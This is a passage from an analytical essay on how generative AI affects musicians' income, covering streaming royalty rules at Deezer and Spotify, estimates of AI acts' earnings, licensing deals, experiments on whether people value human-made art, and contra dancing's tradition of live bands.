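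### How a royalty pool divides money

A streaming service pays royalties from a pool, which at Deezer is about 70 per cent of revenue. In the simplest system, a song with 1 per cent of the plays earns 1 per cent of the pool. That money goes to the singer's label or distributor, which passes part of it on to her.

Suppose that subscribers play songs 1,000 million times in a month and the pool is $4 million. Generated tracks account for 20 million of the plays. If the service pays for all of them, the uploaders receive 2 per cent of the pool, or $80,000. If it catches 17 million fraudulent plays and leaves them out, 3 million generated plays remain in a total of 983 million:

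3 ÷ 983 = 0.3 per cent

The uploaders' income falls to about $12,000. The next table shows what this means for a singer who has a thousandth of all the plays of human music, and what would happen if generated tracks reached 20 per cent of plays:

| Generated share of plays | Generated plays left out as fraud | Generated share of pool | Singer's royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0% | $4,000 |
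| 2% | none | 2% | $3,920 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.3% | $3,988 |
| 20% | 85% | 3.6% | $3,855 |
| 20% | none, all genuine | 20% | $3,200 |

Catching fraud protects the singer well as long as few people want to hear generated songs. If those songs made up 20 per cent of plays because subscribers liked them, the plays would not be fraudulent, and she would still lose a fifth of her income. She would break even only if generated songs attracted enough new subscribers to enlarge the pool by 25 per cent.

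### Deezer's weights and caps

Deezer says that under the system it introduced in 2023, a play counts double if the artist has had more than 1,000 plays that month from at least 500 different listeners. A play also counts double if the listener searched for the song rather than getting it from an algorithm. A play that meets both conditions counts four times.

This reduces the share paid to generated tracks that few people look for. In the example, if human plays had an average weight of 3 and generated plays a weight of 1, the 3 million remaining generated plays would earn about 0.1 per cent of the pool instead of 0.3. But the weights depend on popularity rather than human authorship, so a popular AI act could presumably qualify for them, while an unknown human singer with 900 plays a month would not get the first one. Complete Music Update's *Deezer is reworking the way it allocates royalties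 again* (2025) reports that critics call such rules a "reverse Robin Hood" because they move money from small artists to stars.

There is also a cap of 1,000 counted plays a month per subscriber, compared with an average of about 600. If an account plays 2,000 songs, each play counts as half. A bot that plays 50,000 songs earns no more than one that plays 1,000, so a fraudster needs many more accounts.

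*Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that Deezer now hopes to switch fully to "user-centric" payment by the end of 2027. Each subscriber's money would then go only to the artists that subscriber plays. About a third of Deezer's label partners have agreed, but the major labels have not confirmed the timetable (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés*).

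Suppose Anna and Ben each pay $10, of which $7 goes into the pool. Anna plays 100 songs by human singers, and Ben leaves 900 generated tracks running while he works. If every play counts equally, the generated tracks earn 90 per cent of the $14, or $12.60. Under user-centric payment, they earn only Ben's $7. Fraud with paid accounts would also lose money, since a fake subscriber who pays $10 can get back at most $7. Stolen accounts could still be profitable, and human singers would still get none of Ben's $7.

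### Deezer's labels and Spotify's badges

Since 2025 Deezer has excluded tracks it identifies as fully generated from its recommendations and its own playlists, and has tagged the albums they appear on. In July 2026 it said it would also delete generated tracks that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026) reports that a filter due in December will let subscribers hide fully generated songs from search results. The filter won't cover AI-assisted songs, which Deezer finds harder to detect.

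These measures make the low share of plays hard to interpret. Deezer attributes it to keeping generated tracks out of recommendations, so 1 to 3 per cent is not the share these tracks would get if the service treated all songs alike. However, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57 per cent of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists. Most streaming users think they have none. Generated songs could still be a tiny share of listening. If only 3 in every 1,000 saved songs were generated, spread at random, about 59 per cent of people with 300 saved songs would have at least one.

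Spotify took longer to limit its recommendations of generated music. In summer 2025 a generated band called The Velvet Sundown drew millions of plays within weeks while posing as human, and its songs appeared in listeners' personalised Discover Weekly playlists (Michigan Public, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026). In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists who are not real people. Artists can apply the label themselves, and Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those with larger audiences. By default it no longer recommends music by AI Personas, although their followers may still see it.

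Deezer labels the recording, while Spotify's badge concerns the artist's public identity. If someone uploaded hundreds of songs from Suno under his own name and photograph, Deezer would tag the songs, but Spotify would not give him a badge. Spotify separately offers voluntary credits for AI vocals, lyrics or production, and warns that a song without one may still involve AI. These credits can describe AI-assisted work in more detail than Deezer's tag if the artist is honest.

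Spotify also filters spam, such as mass uploads and duplicates, and said in autumn 2025 that it had removed over 75 million spam tracks in a year. That figure covers all spam, whether or not it was made with AI. Spotify pays royalties on the same terms whatever tools an artist used, while Tidal pays nothing for generated songs, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. If Deezer did the same as Tidal, the singer in the example would earn only $12 on top of her $3,988. The stronger argument for Tidal's rule is that it removes a reason to upload generated songs.

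### What the leading AI acts earn

Kapwing, a company that sells AI editing software, estimated in July 2026 that the leading AI acts had earned about $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube. According to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*, the top ten on Spotify made about $2.38 million from 595 million plays. The most successful, a 1950s-style blues act called Enlly Blue, earned its uploader about $380,000.

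These earnings are estimates, not recorded payments. Dividing the Spotify earnings by the plays gives exactly 0.4 cents, so Kapwing seems to have multiplied public play counts by a standard rate. The YouTube estimate of $3.7 million from 1.75 billion views is about 0.2 cents a view. This method can't account for plays that a service later rejected as fraudulent, or for the distributor's share.

The list may also include acts that don't belong on it. About $2 million of the YouTube money went to Cherry 葵 Nightcore, whose creator says she remixes music with traditional equipment, though Kapwing suspects that the tracks are generated. Without her, the total drops to about $4.1 million. BOI WHAT puts AI-generated SpongeBob vocals over a human musician's recordings, so its music is only partly generated.

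A few uploaders have clearly made good money, but the sums are small for the industry. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, and $2.38 million is about 0.02 per cent of that. The estimate leaves out thousands of smaller AI acts, which may earn more together. Even so, selling the generators is currently the larger business. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Suno has reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million, almost fifty times Kapwing's total for the leading acts.

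### The forecast of a 24 per cent loss

The most widely quoted estimate of the harm to musicians is much higher. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24 per cent of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. CISAC is a confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers. Deezer cites the forecast as nearly 25 per cent, or up to €4 billion.

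PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) starts with the money that collecting societies gathered in 2023, divides it by type of use and projects each part to 2028 as though generative AI did not exist. It then estimates what share of each part fully generated music would take. It does not count AI-assisted songs as a loss.

The 24 per cent loss is therefore relative to what income would have been in 2028 without AI, not to today's income. If songwriters now receive €100 and would have received €125 in 2028 without AI, a 24 per cent loss leaves them with €95, only 5 per cent less than they receive now. The forecast also covers only royalties that go through collecting societies, so it leaves out most of what singers earn from their recordings.

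The estimated shares matter most, and they come largely from expert judgement. PMP Strategy interviewed about 50 people across the music and audiovisual industries and held workshops with CISAC's members, who also helped validate the assumptions. These people know the business well, but many represent songwriters who want stronger copyright protection. In 2024 there was also little evidence of actual losses to check their views against.

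PMP Strategy expected generated songs to spread mainly through mood playlists such as "Morning Motivation", and thought services might generate tracks themselves to save on royalties. Deezer and Spotify have instead stopped recommending much of this music. Generated tracks on Deezer would get about 0.3 per cent of a simple royalty pool, and that share would have to grow eightyfold in two years to reach 24 per cent.

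This comparison is rough. The 24 per cent figure is an average across all uses of music, and losses could be much larger in advertising or shops than in streaming. Deezer is also a small service with unusually strict rules. But so far, streaming data give the forecast little support.

Some generated music never reaches a streaming service. Suno's users were making about 860,000 tracks a day in July 2024, while Deezer was receiving about 10,000 generated tracks a day half a year later. People may spend time making songs on Suno instead of listening to human singers, but this doesn't shrink the singers' royalty pool as long as they keep their streaming subscriptions. If many people cancelled because Suno was enough for them, the pool would shrink, and the cause wouldn't be apparent from Deezer's share-of-plays figures.

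### Background and production music

Production music is ready-made music that film-makers and advertisers license. Like a stock photograph, it has mostly product value. Someone who needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar for a video probably doesn't mind who plays it, and few viewers will ask. Shops and hotels similarly buy music for its atmosphere.

PMP Strategy judged that the generators of 2024 were already good enough for background listening. It mentions press agencies and producers of low-budget programmes using generated scores to cut costs. These scores directly replace composers' work. Deezer's tags and filters can't prevent this, because the producer doesn't have to upload the track to a streaming service. We therefore can't use Deezer's data to estimate how many composers have lost such work.

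Generated music also has a price advantage here that AI pictures didn't have in the stock library, where every picture cost the same. Shops have to pay royalties to play ordinary recordings, but generated music may come without them. The French collecting society Sacem is trying to make licensed music more convenient, which may matter more to shopkeepers than any appeal to support musicians. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer signe avec la Sacem pour les commerces indépendants*, reports that Sacem plans a service for independent shops, built on Deezer's technology and due to launch gradually by early 2027.

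Streaming services could replace background music with their own tracks. In 2023, "noise" such as rain sounds made up about 2 per cent of plays on Deezer, and Deezer (2023) planned to replace it with its own recordings and exclude them from the royalty pool. This exclusion affects how much musicians are paid. If a service filled 10 per cent of plays with its own generated piano music, human musicians would still share the whole of a $4 million pool if those plays were excluded, but the service would keep $400,000 if they were counted. Pianists who specialise in music for sleeping would lose out either way, because the generated music would replace theirs.

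### Licensing deals with Suno and Udio

Warner and BMG worked with Suno on its latest models, but The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Sony was still suing Udio and that Suno faced claims from record labels.

A deal with a label doesn't necessarily bring a musician much money. In the paper that gives Suno's revenue, Zhang and colleagues write that most existing licences charge a flat fee for a whole catalogue or genre. If a generator pays $10 million for a million songs, the label receives $10 a song, however often the model draws on it and however fast the generator's revenue grows. The singer's contract with the label determines her share. Independent musicians outside the deal get nothing from it.

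Royalties would be fairer if someone could measure how much each musician's catalogue contributes to the generated songs. The paper proposes a contract with a flat fee plus a royalty on the revenue attributed to the musician. If *I* is how well the measurement tracks her true contribution, usually from 0 to 1, and *α* is how strongly she dislikes unpredictable income, then:

royalty rate = *I* ÷ *α*

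With an *I* of 0.5 and an *α* of 2, she would receive a quarter of the revenue attributed to her, plus the flat fee. If the measurement is mostly noise, *I* is close to zero and nearly all her pay should be the flat fee.

Measurements of each musician's contribution are currently too noisy to set royalties. Zhang and colleagues' tests included an audio generator trained on 22 musicians' catalogues. For six of the musicians, one method's estimates tended to fall as their real contribution rose, so their royalties would have fallen too. Two methods could also rank musicians similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which would lead to vastly different pay. The tests used small models, but they suggest that hard bargaining by the generator companies is not the only reason for flat fees.

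Bargaining still affects the size of the fee. A musician who refuses a licence keeps her recordings out of the model, but she still has to compete with the songs it generates after training on other musicians' recordings. The more musicians sign, the better the model becomes and the less she can expect to earn by refusing. She may therefore accept a fee that is smaller than the income she has already lost to generated songs.

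## Experiments on whether people value human authorship

The earlier example of a market for novels assumed that readers would pay $6 for a human-written book and $2 for an AI-written one. Experiments so far give little support for such a price gap. People tend to rate a work lower when they believe AI made it, but in two experiments with real stakes, telling buyers that AI had made something did not detectably reduce what they offered for it.

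These experiments address three separate questions, whose answers can differ: whether people can tell generated work from human work, which they prefer when nobody tells them which is which, and whether a label changes what they feel or pay.

### Telling generated work from human work

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who got 60.6 per cent right on average, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants took 42 per cent of the AI pictures for human work and 37 per cent of the human pictures for AI. The blogger had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, so careless AI work is probably easier to spot. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It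 Live?*, cite a similar experiment in which about 12,500 people were right about 62 per cent of the time.

AI songs are at least as hard to identify. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, each with one AI song that a Suno user had shared online and one song by an independent musician. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked out one as AI were right 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66 per cent of the time, perhaps because oddities in the voice stand out more beside a similar song. However, the random pairs used only five AI songs and the similar pairs ten, so the choice of songs may explain part of the difference.

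Those percentages also leave out the 43 per cent of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If these count as errors, listeners identified the AI song about a third of the time. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and people who already knew about AI music did better, and older listeners did worse.

### The claim that 97 per cent can't tell

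Deezer announced in November 2025 that 97 per cent of 9,000 people in eight countries could not tell AI music from human music. The research company Ipsos had played them two AI songs and one real one. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

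O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge, explains that anyone who got even one of the three songs wrong counted as unable to tell the difference. Someone who flipped a coin for each song would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5 per cent of the time. Only 3 per cent of the participants did, which is much worse than chance, so an inability to hear the difference can't by itself explain the result.

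A likely reason is that people called most of the songs human. Suppose a listener hears no difference at all but answers "human" four times out of five. She is right about each AI song 20 per cent of the time and about the real one 80 per cent of the time, so her chance of passing is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent

This is almost exactly Deezer's result. Such a listener would identify about 40 per cent of individual songs correctly. O'Brien played the same songs to ten people. They were right 43 per cent of the time, and one got all three right. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered "real".

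The survey is therefore decent evidence that listeners assume a human made what they hear, but three rock songs can't represent all AI music. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from a figure suggesting that people can't identify AI music by ear. Wendel was still repeating the 97 per cent figure in October 2026.

The 2026 edition of the survey has a similar problem. Wendel contrasts the 74 per cent of streaming users who think their playlists contain no fully generated music with the 57 per cent of October's newcomers to Deezer who had some in theirs. These are different groups, since the 74 per cent comes from a survey of 6,672 users of various streaming services. Only if they were the same people would the figures show that at least 31 per cent were mistaken (74 + 57 − 100). People who bother to move their playlists to Deezer may have saved more songs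 than most, which would make it more likely that at least one was generated.

### Preferences without a label

After judging the 50 pictures, the blog's readers could name a favourite. Of those who did, 55.6 per cent chose an AI picture, slightly more than the 52 per cent expected if they had no preference. Even readers who loathed AI art often chose one:

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was an AI picture | Believed their AI favourite was human | Other readers who judged the same pictures human |
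|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 47% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 43% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 38% |

Readers who disliked AI art chose AI pictures that other people also thought were made by humans (last column), which partly explains the pattern. Someone can dislike AI art in general and still mistake a good example for human work, so these choices aren't hypocritical.

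Earlier experiments found stronger preferences for AI pictures. In van Hees and Varlet's *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), people shown unlabelled pairs of artworks preferred those made by the image generator DALL·E 2. In an experiment by Grassini and Koivisto, 201 people rated 40 images, half of them made by AI. They liked the AI images more overall but gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI-made. For music, Figueiredo and colleagues cite a comparison by Grötschla and colleagues in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to similar ones by independent artists.

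All these results depend on who chose the works. The blog's AI pictures came from people who make AI art and presumably sent in good ones, while its human pictures were well-regarded works from the fifteenth century onwards. The results might not hold for pictures picked at random from Pixiv. Still, human artists can't count on audiences to prefer their work for its looks or sound alone.

Grassini and Koivisto's second finding has two possible explanations. Believing that AI made an image may make people like it less, or people may assume that an image they dislike was made by AI. Chen and colleagues also found a link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it. The blog's readers were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite. The link was just as strong when the favourite was made by AI, so people's ability to recognise great paintings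 doesn't fully explain it.

The blog's readers named their favourites after judging who had made each picture, so both explanations remain possible. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems first and guessed the author afterwards. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it, even though the AI poems had higher ratings on average. This suggests that people treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human author, although they may have started guessing the author while they read.

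### What a label changes

Label experiments avoid this ambiguity because the researcher decides what people believe about who made a work. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, combines many of these experiments, which date from January 2017 to September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. An AI label had a small negative effect on people's emotional responses to a work and how much they valued it (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on how much meaning they found in it (26 studies). The results varied so much that De Rooij doubts the bias holds everywhere.

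Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the authorship labels swapped. Participants favoured passages labelled human by 13.7 percentage points. AI models that judged the same passages showed a bias of 34.3 points, so a seller can't assume that an AI reviewer would be neutral about authorship.

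In music the effect is less certain. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI tracks to 178 people in three groups. Average liking, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.88 in the group told that AI had composed the music and 3.18 in the group told that it came from film soundtracks. It was 2.87 in the third group, which was told that some tracks were by AI and some by humans, and was asked to guess which were which.

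So the AI label did no more harm than suspicion of AI. The soundtrack label helped, but it may have done so partly by making listeners think of films. After adjusting for listeners' attitudes to AI, personality and musical tastes, Stammer and colleagues found a gap of 0.21 that was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes mattered more than the label.

This claim is too strong. The researchers assigned listeners to groups at random, so attitudes should have been similar in each group anyway, and a gap of up to 0.43 is still within the margin of error. They also measured attitudes after the listening, when the label could already have affected them. Listeners rated tracks by Suno 0.59 points higher than those by its competitor Stable Audio, a bigger difference than the label made.

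*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art described as a collaboration between a human and AI less than human art but more than AI art. Columbia Business School reports that, in the same research, a human label raised a work's value only when people saw it alongside work labelled AI. A gallery that shows only human work may therefore gain little by saying so, while an artist on a site full of labelled AI pictures could gain more.

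### Experiments with real payments

A lower rating affects an artist's income only if it changes what people buy. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, but they didn't have to spend any money to say so.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared what people say with what they do. They gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much they would pay or work to read the rest. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in how long people read or in how much they would pay or work to reach the end. In *Is this a Bad sign for Human creativity?*, the same researchers report that almost 40 per cent of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less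 for an AI story. Perhaps people who have started a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it.

The most thorough test is an experimental market for small computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 amateurs and 180 creative-industry professionals design games with an AI coding agent. The designers started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and could improve it over three rounds of messages. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single design for the same kind of game, without being able to test or revise it, and the coding agent built that too.

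Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A spinner picked a random price. If it was below a buyer's maximum, she paid that price and played the new game. Otherwise, she played the plain one for free. Her stated maximum affected whether she bought the new game but not what she paid, so she had no reason to understate or overstate what it was worth to her.

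In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In a later study, 549 new buyers also offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', though the difference was smaller. The designers had expected their own games to do better, and the professionals predicted that the AI's games would fetch 17 cents less than theirs.

Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who had designed each game and did not tell others. The AI's games sold for 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference either. Buyers could not tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones without labels, but those who saw labels remembered them correctly for 93 per cent of games.

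The experiment doesn't rule out a modest premium for human work. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents, so disclosure could have helped human-designed games by up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of their 37-cent average. A premium of that size would matter to an illustrator, but it would be far smaller than the gap between $2 and $6 in the novels example.

A more serious limitation is that AI wrote all the code for the "human" games. A person supplied ideas, which for the amateurs came to about 60 words a game. Someone who would pay extra for a hand-drawn portrait may not pay extra for a game that a stranger prompted. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results extend to music and books, where stars are important, and suggest that buyers might care more if they got to know the maker.

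There is less evidence on pictures that people can keep. In *The Creativity of AI*, participants bid for commissioned drawings and for AI works based on them, and the AI landscapes drew higher bids. Heinrich (2026) registered auctions in *Valuing AI Art* for artworks and for mugs with poems on them, in which only some bidders learn whether a human or an AI created the art or poem. A mug is a better test than a one-minute game in at least one respect, because its owner can show it to visitors.

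### Why people might prefer a human maker

The usual explanation is that people tend to think something is better if it was hard to make, and *Struggle Premium* attributes its respondents' answers to this. Buyers in the first game experiment had just designed games themselves, so they knew what the work involved, yet they paid no detectable premium for it. But the work was only typing three messages to a coding agent, so the experiment provides little evidence of what people would pay for a painting that took a month.

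A second possibility is that people want to hear from another person. This fits the meta-analysis, in which AI labels reduced the meaning people found in a work more than their enjoyment of it. Some of Stammer and colleagues' listeners said that an artist's personality or the history behind a song influenced their judgement. The Chinese commissioners whom Shen and colleagues interviewed valued talking with the artist as part of what they paid for. They knew about image generators and still hired people, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer. But they belong to a community that strongly discourages AI, so we can't infer much about other buyers from them.

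People can also object to AI art on moral grounds without thinking human work is better in any way. Some listeners in the music experiment objected that AI replaces musicians or learns from their recordings without consent. Scientific American describes experiments in which people who had learned how AI art was created did not find it more morally acceptable when they heard it had been exhibited, sold or praised. Licences like those Suno has signed with labels could weaken objections to training without permission, but they wouldn't address objections to replacing musicians.

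The status explanation has the least evidence. Visitors can infer something about an owner's taste or wealth from an original painting, but not from a picture anyone could generate in seconds. The game and story experiments don't support this explanation, because their participants had no visitors to impress. Status also depends on other people believing that a human made the work, so it would give buyers a reason to want certificates even if they themselves trusted the artist.

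These explanations imply different prices. If people want contact with a maker, commissions and concerts should keep a premium that stock pictures never had. If they want status, the premium could grow as generated work becomes more common and human work scarcer. An experiment that separately varied effort, contact with the artist, the source of the training data and whether others can see the purchase would be more useful than another comparison of two labels.

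### Whether the premium will last

De Rooij found that the bias varied in size with participants' age, and suggests that a generational shift may be under way. PsyPost quotes him comparing today's reactions with early anxieties about photography, which is now an established art. But a difference between age groups at one point in time doesn't show how anyone's views will change. Young people may come to care more about authorship as they grow older, or older people may get used to AI.

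So far, growing use of AI has not made people noticeably fonder of AI music. Between Deezer's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of people who had used AI at least a few times rose from 72 to 84 per cent, while the share of streaming users who would listen to a fully generated song out of curiosity fell from 66 to 61 per cent. The share who thought AI was a valuable tool for making music dropped by 17 points to 37 per cent in the United States, while in Brazil it was 61 per cent. Michigan Public reports that listeners surveyed by the data company Luminate are least comfortable with AI songs that imitate existing artists, and that among young users comfort with this use has fallen most.

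Opposition to AI weakened on at least one question. The share of streaming users who wanted to filter out fully generated music fell from 45 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2026. But surveys like these are poor evidence of what people will buy, as Abel and Johnson's readers demonstrated. People may say for decades that they prefer human work without paying more for it. Repeating the same paid experiment every year with new participants would show whether any premium is growing or shrinking.

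The game designers valued human involvement more clearly than the buyers did. About 81 per cent were at least moderately proud of their game, and 71.5 per cent were willing to pay for a personal link to keep or share it. Watching the AI design a game reduced their pride slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on how much they enjoyed designing their next one. They still valued the process of making a game after seeing that AI could do it better, at least during an experiment that took most people under an hour. However, they worked alone, so the experiment did not test whether people would miss their collaborators if AI replaced them.

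## Contra dancing and its rule of live music

Contra dancers could have replaced their musicians with records generations ago, but nearly all of them still dance to a live band. Walkowitz (2010) explains in *City Folk* that couples in a contra dance line up across from one another in long rows. Two couples dance a sequence together to 32 bars of music, then each moves along the row and repeats it with the next couple. A caller teaches the sequence and prompts the dancers. When Walkowitz wrote, the Country Dance and Song Society (CDSS) had over 250 affiliated groups, most of them for contra dancing.

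Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Dance as a Model For Post-AI Culture*, writes that dancers insist on live music because they want performers who belong to the community, a chance for anyone to start playing, and tunes that change along with the dancing. He doesn't claim that live music sounds better. If someone put soundproof one-way glass in front of the band and secretly played a recording of great musicians, he thinks the evening would probably go very well. He suggests that other groups could make similar choices about AI, with some embracing it, some refusing it and some mixing the two. He isn't worried about losing the music he loves, because "economically it's been obsolete for decades".

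The argument holds only if members care about how people make the music as well as how it sounds, and can tell when somebody breaks the rule. Enough people must also keep learning to play, although few can earn a living from it, and AI must resemble records closely enough for the history of dance music to be a useful guide.

### Records and the square dance boom

Kaufman contrasts contra dancing with square dancing, a related form in which four couples stand in a square. He says square dancing grew enormously from the late 1940s, partly because a caller needed only a record player, some dancers and a hall. Reese (1999), in *Choreography Transition, Electronics & Recordings*, also credits the amplifier, which let one caller direct a large crowd without shouting and make up the sequence on the spot. Small 45 rpm discs then made musicians unnecessary. Reese thinks modern square dancing could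 not have spread around the world without the record companies.

Dance records had existed for decades by then. The Library of Congress (2022) describes a Victor recording of "Too Much Mustard" from February 1913 that stayed in the catalogue for nearly ten years. Square dancers therefore kept their bands long after dance records appeared, and gave them up only when amplifiers and a large supply of suitable records made recorded music convenient.

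Chip Hendrickson (1988), who began calling in 1951, remembers a gradual change. In the early 1950s most dances he knew still had live music, though the smaller groups let callers use records to save money. In 1958 a figure called Square Through became popular. It took eleven steps, which didn't fit the music's four- and eight-bar phrases, so dancers had to ignore the phrasing. Callers began competing to invent new figures. A band's ability to shape its playing to the dance was presumably less useful once the dance no longer followed the music.

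By 1988 a newcomer to club square dancing needed forty or more lessons. Southwestern Connecticut had fewer clubs than twelve years earlier, although its population had grown by nearly 25 per cent. Hendrickson blames the decline on complexity, so his account is not evidence that recorded music ruined square dancing. The remaining dancers still enjoy dancing together without live musicians. Kaufman reports in *Embracing Amateurs to Get Experts* (2026) that several of his friends love it and compare the higher levels to solving physical puzzles together.

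### How contra dancing got its bands back

Kaufman says contra dancing came through the folk revival of the 1970s with a strong commitment to live music. In much of the country, it would be more accurate to say that contra dancing regained its live bands during the revival. Hendrickson says traditional dancing continued quietly in New England, but Connecticut had only two or three regular traditional dances left when the revival began. By the mid-1980s, people could dance to a live band somewhere in the state every Saturday.

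*The end of a revival* (Ham, 2012) describes how this happened in Greenfield, Massachusetts. In 1980 the fiddler and caller David Kaynor began renting the local Grange's hall for Friday dances. The Grange is a farmers' organisation, and its older members there associated dances with brawls. On some nights so few people put their $2 in the fiddle case that the band couldn't pay the rent. A Grange member named Clarence Turner told them to make it up later, and they eventually did. When Ham wrote, 50 to 100 people were coming every Friday and Saturday.

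Musicians had their own reasons for starting dances. Kaynor fiddled at the dances he ran. Jamison says in *Old-Time Square Dancing in the 21st Century* (2004) that many new square dances of the 1970s grew out of the old-time music community, as places for both musicians and dancers to gather. He later helped start a square dance that gradually became a contra dance. Kaufman writes that live dance music is still here because "we want it to be", and this "we" includes people who want to play and will do it for very little money.

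Records may also have suited contras badly. A contra can last ten minutes, which gives each couple time to travel along the row, while one side of a single held three or four minutes of music. That limit may have helped the bands at first, but a digital file can be any length. Contra dances still have bands, which is decent evidence that dancers prefer live music.

The rule is not absolute. Kaufman calls the live tradition "near-exclusive" in his July article. *Live Music and Technology* (Kaufman) treats liveness as a matter of degree, with a recording that nobody controls at one extreme and a band that adjusts to the dancers at the other. A DJ who alters the sound to suit the room is somewhere in between.

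Contra dancing is also unusual among social dances in keeping live music. BTW Berkshires' *Contra dance is alive and growing in the Berkshires* calls the local dances one of the few chances people still have to dance to live music. Most social dances probably use recorded music, so contra dancing shows that a group can keep human musicians, but not that most groups will.

### What a live band adds to the dance

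Kaufman's one-way glass may make recorded music seem closer to live music than it is. In 1990 the researcher Mary Dart interviewed callers and musicians about how bands and dancers affect each other, and CDSS's *The Contra Dance Event* gives many examples. A band can play more softly as the dancers move away down the hall and louder as they return. It can let one player improvise alone and then bring everyone back in, which makes the dancers shout. The fiddler Pete Sutherland said he improvised more when the dancers did.

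A band also makes the caller's job easier. The English caller Hume points out in his 1999 article *Live Music* that with a band he can change his programme halfway through the evening, or tell the musicians to keep playing when people are enjoying themselves. With recorded music he has to search for the right track, and its length is fixed.

So part of the band's advantage is product value, since the music fits the dance better. Dancers might not notice the difference in a single dance, but many probably would over an evening. This advantage is also the easiest for AI to erode, because software with a camera and a microphone could follow the dancers and adjust the music to them. A group that hired musicians only for their responsiveness would then have no reason to keep them. Kaufman's reasons would still apply, because none of them depends on the sound.

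### Participatory music

The ethnomusicologist Thomas Turino gives a fuller account of those reasons in *Music as Social Life* (2008), which has a chapter on old-time music and dance. *Notes on Thomas Turino's Music as Social Life* (2013) summarises the four ways of making music that he distinguishes. Participatory performance has only participants and potential participants, rather than artists and an audience, and its main aim is to involve as many people as possible. In presentational performance, such as a concert, artists prepare music for people who don't join in. The other two are high-fidelity recording, which represents a live performance, and studio audio art, which is recorded music that doesn't. A song by Suno fits best into studio audio art.

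Hein's *Participatory music vs presentational music* lists typical features of participatory music. The form is cyclical and very repetitive, the sound is dense, and the tuning and timing are loose. Beginners can play the simplest parts, such as a steady shaker rhythm, while experts have room to show off. The loose tuning helps beginners join in because nobody hears their wrong notes, but a listener with headphones might consider it a fault. A listening test that compares such music with generated songs therefore penalises some of the features that let people take part.

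Contra dancing fits the description only partly. Everyone on the floor takes part, but the band is usually small and has practised. In *Peircean Phenomenology and Musical Experience*, Turino (2012) describes playing banjo in a band led by his son Matt. He gets grouchy if he goes too long without playing. The tunes are short and keep repeating, the caller decides when to stop, and most people are too busy dancing to watch him. All this helps him reach what psychologists call flow, complete absorption in an activity. The best moments come when he responds to something Matt plays with a matching phrase before he has thought about it.

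A recording would give the dancers music but take all of this away from Turino. He is only one enthusiast, but other musicians say similar things. *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) describes a study in which musicians composed either with another participant or with an AI system, then discussed AI's future role in music. One said that when music isn't a commodity, "100% of the value" was the fun of making it with someone else. But the AI was an older model, and musicians might enjoy composing with a livelier one more. Another participant most enjoyed turning ideas into music, which people can also do alone.

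### Games, tango and cooking

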